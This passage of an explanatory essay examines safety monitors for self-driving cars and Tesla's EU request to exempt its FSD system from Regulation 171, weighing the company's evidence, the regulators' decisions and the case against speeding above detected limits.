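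To show that the road is clear, the main system removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits the rest. Each remaining point is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor then checks three conditions:

1. Every point is at least the stopping distance away, which would be 26.25 metres in the earlier example.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
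3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its reflections, the removal leaves a gap. The monitor then rejects the certificate and prevents the action, without needing to recognise the branch. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The monitor had 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the controller, and the researchers proved by hand that it carries out its checks correctly. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a road.

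#### Objections and answers

The permitted gaps determine which obstacles the monitor can miss. If a LiDAR's rows of beams are 2 degrees apart, the rows are about 0.9 metres apart at 26 metres, so someone lying on the road could fit between them. Jackson and colleagues reply that every safety limit involves such thresholds, and that their design works with whatever thresholds engineers consider appropriate. That is fair, but a proof about the monitor's code then offers little reassurance if the thresholds are poorly chosen.

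A second objection is that the car may stop unnecessarily if a fault prevents the main system from producing a valid certificate. Jackson and colleagues find it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is more problematic when stopping is itself risky. The objection weakens their claim to have achieved all three properties because, although the monitor is verifiable, how often it intervenes depends on the main system, which nobody has verified.

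Certified Control also assumes that engineers can justify the main system's design with a logical argument, which is difficult for end-to-end networks. A separate program might still assemble certificates for such a network, since evidence of a clear road does not depend on how the network chose its path. Traffic rules are a greater obstacle, because laser reflections can show that a space is empty but not that no stop sign applies or that a school bus has switched off its signals.

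The argument that the three properties are incompatible is informal, and its strength depends on the surroundings. The indoor robot of Corsi and colleagues is a possible counterexample for buildings, where there is no snow and nearly every reflection comes from something solid. It used LiDAR distances with almost no interpretation, avoided collisions in its trials and completed as many tasks as it did without its shield. The argument still looks strong for public roads. *AutoAgent0* achieved a good balance between avoiding collisions and making progress only by adding complex perception, including a vision-language model, which removed the prospect of a simple proof.

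### Deriving monitors from verified properties

Somebody also has to write the monitors. In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues proposed deriving them from properties that engineers have already verified, with help from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The paper is a research agenda, not a report on a working system. It suggests roughly this sequence:

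1. Engineers verify a property of the system or one of its parts, along with the assumptions that it needs.
2. They determine which of the quantities involved the machine can observe during operation, and how much history the monitor has to store.
3. A foundation model translates the property into a candidate monitor.
4. An independent tool checks the candidate against the original property and rejects it if the two differ.
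5. Tests help to set numerical thresholds that the proof does not supply.
6. The finished monitor runs in a Simplex architecture and decides when the verified controller takes over.

The fourth step makes the proposal attractive because engineers would not have to trust the foundation model. If the model drops an exception or reverses an inequality, the check should catch the error. However, the check compares the monitor only with the formal property. If the engineers have written "slow down at a stop sign" where the law requires a stop, a monitor that enforces the wrong rule will pass the check.

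Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties are impossible to monitor, because they concern the future or something that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check. They also state that a threshold estimated from tests does not become a guarantee when a monitor uses it. Their monitors would rely on an explicit description of the scene, so if that description leaves out a pedestrian, even a correctly derived monitor will let the car drive on.

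## When behaviour and requirement disagree, which should change?

When a car breaks a requirement, engineers usually try to change the car. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, breaks some of the European rules for such systems, but the company has instead asked regulators there for five exemptions. It has published its reasons and much of its evidence, so outsiders can examine the request in some detail.

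### Regulation 171 and Article 39

UN Regulation 171 sets the technical requirements for driver control assistance systems such as FSD. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle or component first, as the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, 2018/858, allows an authority to approve new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, set out the conditions in a presentation for the RDW. The manufacturer must:

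1. Explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules.
2. Describe its effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level" of protection to the rules in question.
3. Present test results that prove this equivalence.

The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, although other member states may recognise it. To extend it to the whole EU, the European Commission needs the support of a committee of national representatives. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

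An exemption under Article 39 changes the technical rules for the car but not the speed limit. Countries that have approved FSD say that drivers remain responsible for obeying traffic law, according to CNA's *EU vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving system pushed back*. A regulator can therefore approve a car that exceeds the limit by itself, and the police can still fine the driver.

### The five exemptions

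Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of the application, lists these requests:

| Exemption | What the car would be allowed to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually |
| 2 | Do the same on other roads |
| 3 | Start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems inattentive or is receiving a warning |
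| 4 | Exceed the regulation's limits on lateral acceleration |
| 5 | Raise its maximum speed above the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic |

Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and equals *v*²/*r* at speed *v* and radius *r*. In its evidence on the fourth exemption, Tesla counts events with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² or more. On a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres, a car reaches that value at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h.

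The fifth request applies to two situations. The car may have detected the wrong limit, for example because it read the sign for a side road. Driving faster than the detected limit then breaks no law. Or the detected limit may be correct and the other drivers may be speeding, in which case the car also breaks it.

### Is a learned system incompatible with fixed rules?

Tesla argues that its network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it learns to imitate good human driving and chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". It also argues that the regulation prevents the system from taking safe actions it has learned, and limits comfort so much that fewer people would use a system that improves safety. The first argument is that the system cannot follow the rules, while the other two are reasons to dislike them.

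That claim is partly right. Training makes a behaviour likely but does not guarantee it, and a fixed limit can rule out a sensible action. For example, swerving around a child may need more than 3 m/s². Gouweleeuw and Mostert agree that specific limits are sometimes impractical for end-to-end systems, and add that traditional tests are hard to repeat on them. A regulator could handle poor repeatability by running each test many times and requiring a minimum pass rate.

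However, engineers can still put fixed limits around a learned system. They can cap the speed command after the network produces it, much as a safety filter corrects a robot's movements. Tesla describes a maximum speed that the software raises in certain cases, so an explicit number already exists. Requests to hold the wheel are also separate from the choice of path. The same committee approved Ford's BlueCruise system in March 2024, and the RDW states that Ford used Article 39 to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's incompatibility argument is therefore strongest for lateral acceleration and weakest for speed.

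### Tesla's evidence

All the data in the application are the company's own and come from customers' cars, test cars with trained drivers, and repeated drives on fixed routes.

#### Fleet comparisons

Tesla compares the rate of collisions per mile with FSD to the rate in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In North America, the rate of major collisions with FSD was 69% lower on main through roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local access roads. Customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

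The groups may still differ in other ways. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control the fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or complexity, and that the results are not causal estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD and manual driving both have 1 collision per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones. If 90% of FSD miles but only 60% of manual miles are easy, the overall rates are 1.3 and 2.2. FSD then appears 41% safer even though it makes no difference. Tesla separates the data by road type, which removes some of this bias but probably not all of it.

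The rates also measure the car and its driver together. If the driver brakes in time to correct the car, the data show no collision. The rates are a fair way to judge a supervised system, but they provide little evidence about whether the learned behaviour is safe by itself.

Article 39 requires protection equivalent to what the waived rules would provide. Comparing FSD with manual driving does not test this directly. A better experiment would run the same system with and without each exemption. For example, one version would keep to the detected speed limit and another would be allowed to exceed it.

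The European data are much smaller. Tesla's test cars drove about 994,000 miles with FSD and had no collision that the company attributed to the system. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3 per million miles. The same test programme recorded 1.95 million miles of manual driving, also without a collision. Nobody can tell from these figures whether FSD or a trained test driver is safer.

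For the third exemption, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an attention warning, but that is still almost 13 million. The data come from Tesla's North American driver monitoring system.

#### Fixed routes in six cities

Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly took cars along one route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose routes with many difficult places and says it had not trained the network on them. Each encounter with a junction, crossing or sign counted as a test. The car failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the drive safe or prevent a traffic violation.

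| Type of test | Tests | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

A car passes hundreds of test points on each drive, so a 99% average still meant about 3.7 failures per drive across the 611 drives Tesla lists. Each drive lasted roughly one to one and a half hours. One intervention may have counted under two headings, such as an intersection and its traffic light, so the number of interventions could be lower than the number of failures. Tesla classifies none of the failures as safety-critical.

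Stop signs have one of the two lowest pass rates, as one would expect from a network that learned from drivers who seldom stop fully. Tesla has said it had to train against this habit. However, the results do not include the reasons for the interventions, and some cars may have missed the sign.

The failures were also concentrated in certain places. Tesla divides its daytime results into six sets, apparently one for each city. In one set, the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, while in two others it failed none. Tesla's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat every test as independent, even though repeated drives past the same bus lane provide little information about other bus lanes.

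#### The speed samples

To support the fifth exemption, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments when a European test car was exceeding the detected speed limit near other traffic. It excluded low-speed cases, which left 680. The car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in all but 12 of these, and it never went faster than the fastest one.

This is reasonable evidence that the system does not race past other cars. But the choice of samples partly explains the result, since a car that follows another cannot stay faster than it for long. Every sample had at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, so none covered empty roads.

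The comparison with other traffic leaves out the legal limit. Tesla concludes that the feature corrects wrongly detected limits without introducing excessive speeding, but to support this, it would need to know how many of the 680 cars were within the true limit. If every car on a 50 km/h street is doing 70, a Tesla that does 70 passes the company's test. Tesla could check each sample against the actual sign or an official map to tell when the feature corrected a perception error and when it broke the law.

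### The Dutch approval

The RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road and be able to take the wheel at once. If a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the system becomes unavailable for a time. The RDW has also temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

The RDW used its own tests as well as Tesla's figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of the regulator's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The RDW also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. After Reuters reported an allegation that Tesla had overstated its safety data, the RDW denied that the company had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety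 data*. The RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Outsiders have to trust its checks to some extent.

The RDW first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" and later "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. Both times it credited strict driver monitoring rather than the quality of the learned driving. It also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which weakens the case for using North American collision rates as evidence in Europe.

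By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The explanation does not define a relevant incident, so it is unclear whether speeding counts.

### Objections and changes

Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), took a largely positive view of the system and did not dispute its safety benefits. It had doubts about icy roads, overtaking on roads with bends and hills, and whether drivers could grasp a moving steering wheel after a sudden mistake. It also examined a second feature that can take the car above the speed limit, which let drivers set an offset of up to 50% above the detected limit. A car could in principle do 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla argued that a car driving exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic when others drive faster. Traficom acknowledged the need for some flexibility but noted that the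 offset also allows deliberate speeding.

Other governments objected more strongly to speeding. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* reports that France refused the system in July because a Tesla could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was faster. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the option to set a speed above the limit. In Brussels, a pedestrians' association tested the car on stretches with a 30 km/h limit and found that it exceeded the limit on 55% of them.

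Stopping distances help explain these objections. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 23 metres ahead, the same car travelling at 70 km/h would still be going about 53 km/h when it hit the child.

Tesla eventually conceded part of this. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister announced an agreement on 6 October to limit the excess to 10%, and that the RDW approved the change on 3 November. The offset now resets to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default. The RDW did not name those functions, so it is unclear whether they include the adjustment to surrounding traffic in the fifth exemption. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

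The RDW found no undesirable effect on how the car drove after these changes, which is good evidence that a fixed numerical limit and a learned driving system can work together. But in the stopping example, a car that starts at 55 km/h, the new maximum in a 50 km/h zone, still hits the child at about 25 km/h.

Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that by early December twelve member states had recognised the Dutch approval, and the Commission was preparing a draft decision for a committee meeting on 15 December. The Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. If the committee rejects the draft, the existing national approvals will expire after six months. France has since changed its position and intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU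 Level* (2026).

### Should a better outcome override the rule?

Supporters of the exemptions can argue that a rule is only a means of preventing harm. Regulators ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel so that they pay attention. If a camera that watches drivers' eyes is better at keeping them attentive, requiring hands on the wheel inconveniences them without making anyone safer. And if the system really prevented 40% of major collisions, each year of delay would mean deaths and injuries that it could have prevented.

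This argument is good when the evidence is about the specific rule that would be relaxed. A lower collision rate for the whole system does not show that every exemption from the rules contributed to it. FSD might prevent many crashes because it never gets tired, and might prevent even more if it also kept to the speed limit.

Average risk can also fall while some people face more of it. Suppose a system prevents 40 collisions between cars but causes 10 extra collisions with pedestrians. The total falls by 30, but the pedestrians are worse off, and they did not choose the system. Tesla breaks down its headline rates by type of road and severity of collision, but not by whether the person hurt was inside or outside a car.

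Rules also help people predict what others will do. A pedestrian who needs six seconds to cross may decide to go when a car is 90 metres away. At 50 km/h the car takes 6.5 seconds to arrive, but at 70 km/h it takes only 4.6. On a road where everyone speeds, a car that keeps to 50 may surprise the drivers behind it. Both concerns are reasonable, but the drivers behind can see the slow car and brake, while the pedestrian may be unable to get out of the way.

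The remaining objection is about who may change a rule. If most drivers exceed a limit, the limit may be too low or the drivers may be careless. Their speed is useful evidence for a council reviewing the limit, but it does not show which explanation is right, and neither does the behaviour of a network trained on their driving. If regulators accept the network's speeding because most drivers already speed, they relax the limit in practice without anyone having decided to raise it.

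#### Revising the rule in public

Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that approval under Article 39 starts a public discussion, under Article 40, of new or amended regulations for the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the exempted technology. Decisions about one company's car may therefore shape the rules for all cars before the public debate has begun.

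The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to this procedure. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) complains of "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". Its letter to the RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), adds that the system seems to go further than amendments to Regulation 171 that were already in preparation. If so, regulators were already revising the same rules more cautiously, and the exemption did not fill a gap they had overlooked.

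On the other hand, those involved in the procedure have responded to criticism. The Dutch minister answered questions in parliament, national authorities raised objections, and Tesla reduced the speed offset. It would also be unreasonable to make every new technology wait for a complete revision of the rules. A limited approval with monthly reports can produce evidence that would not be available in a debate beforehand.

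These arguments favour different answers for different exemptions. Hands-free driving is a reasonable candidate for a trial, because regulators have another way to measure whether the rule's purpose is met. The case for exceeding a correctly detected speed limit is much weaker, because Tesla's study never tested whether doing so is safer and people outside the car bear much of the risk. When the detected limit is wrong, it is better to improve the detection or let the driver correct the number.

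### Outcome standards and prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule states what a car must do, such as stay below 50 km/h, while an outcome standard states how safe the car must be and lets the manufacturer choose the method. Regulation 171 contains many prescriptive rules, and Article 39 adds an outcome standard as an exception to them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on outcomes. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is more demanding than a comparison with average drivers or surrounding traffic, because a careful driver does not speed just because others do. The Act separately requires a vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a good collision record alone.

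Outcome standards suit learned systems because nobody has to foresee every manoeuvre, but safety is slow to measure. An inspector can check a speed cap in an afternoon, while evidence about rare deaths takes many millions of miles of driving to gather, and the company may have updated its software by then. Testing the car against a careful driver is quicker, but someone has to decide how fast that driver reacts and how hard they brake, and those numbers are themselves prescriptive rules. A car can obey every prescriptive rule and still drive badly in a situation the rules don't cover.

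The UN has been preparing a separate regulation for automated driving, in which no human supervises. Traficom thinks self-driving vehicles may be on Finnish roads as early as 2028. Tesla's European system remains under Regulation 171 as long as a driver has to supervise it.

A US case shows how the two kinds of rule can lead to different conclusions when there is no driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petition concerns an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has recorded no crashes or injuries and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

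Even if the videos are genuine, the cars may have missed the signs, failed to recognise that the school zone was active, or matched the speed of other traffic. Under a standard based on collisions, there would be no violation so far, because nobody has been hurt. If the standard is the speed limit, a reliable speed measurement and proof that the zone was active would be enough to establish a violation before a child is hit.
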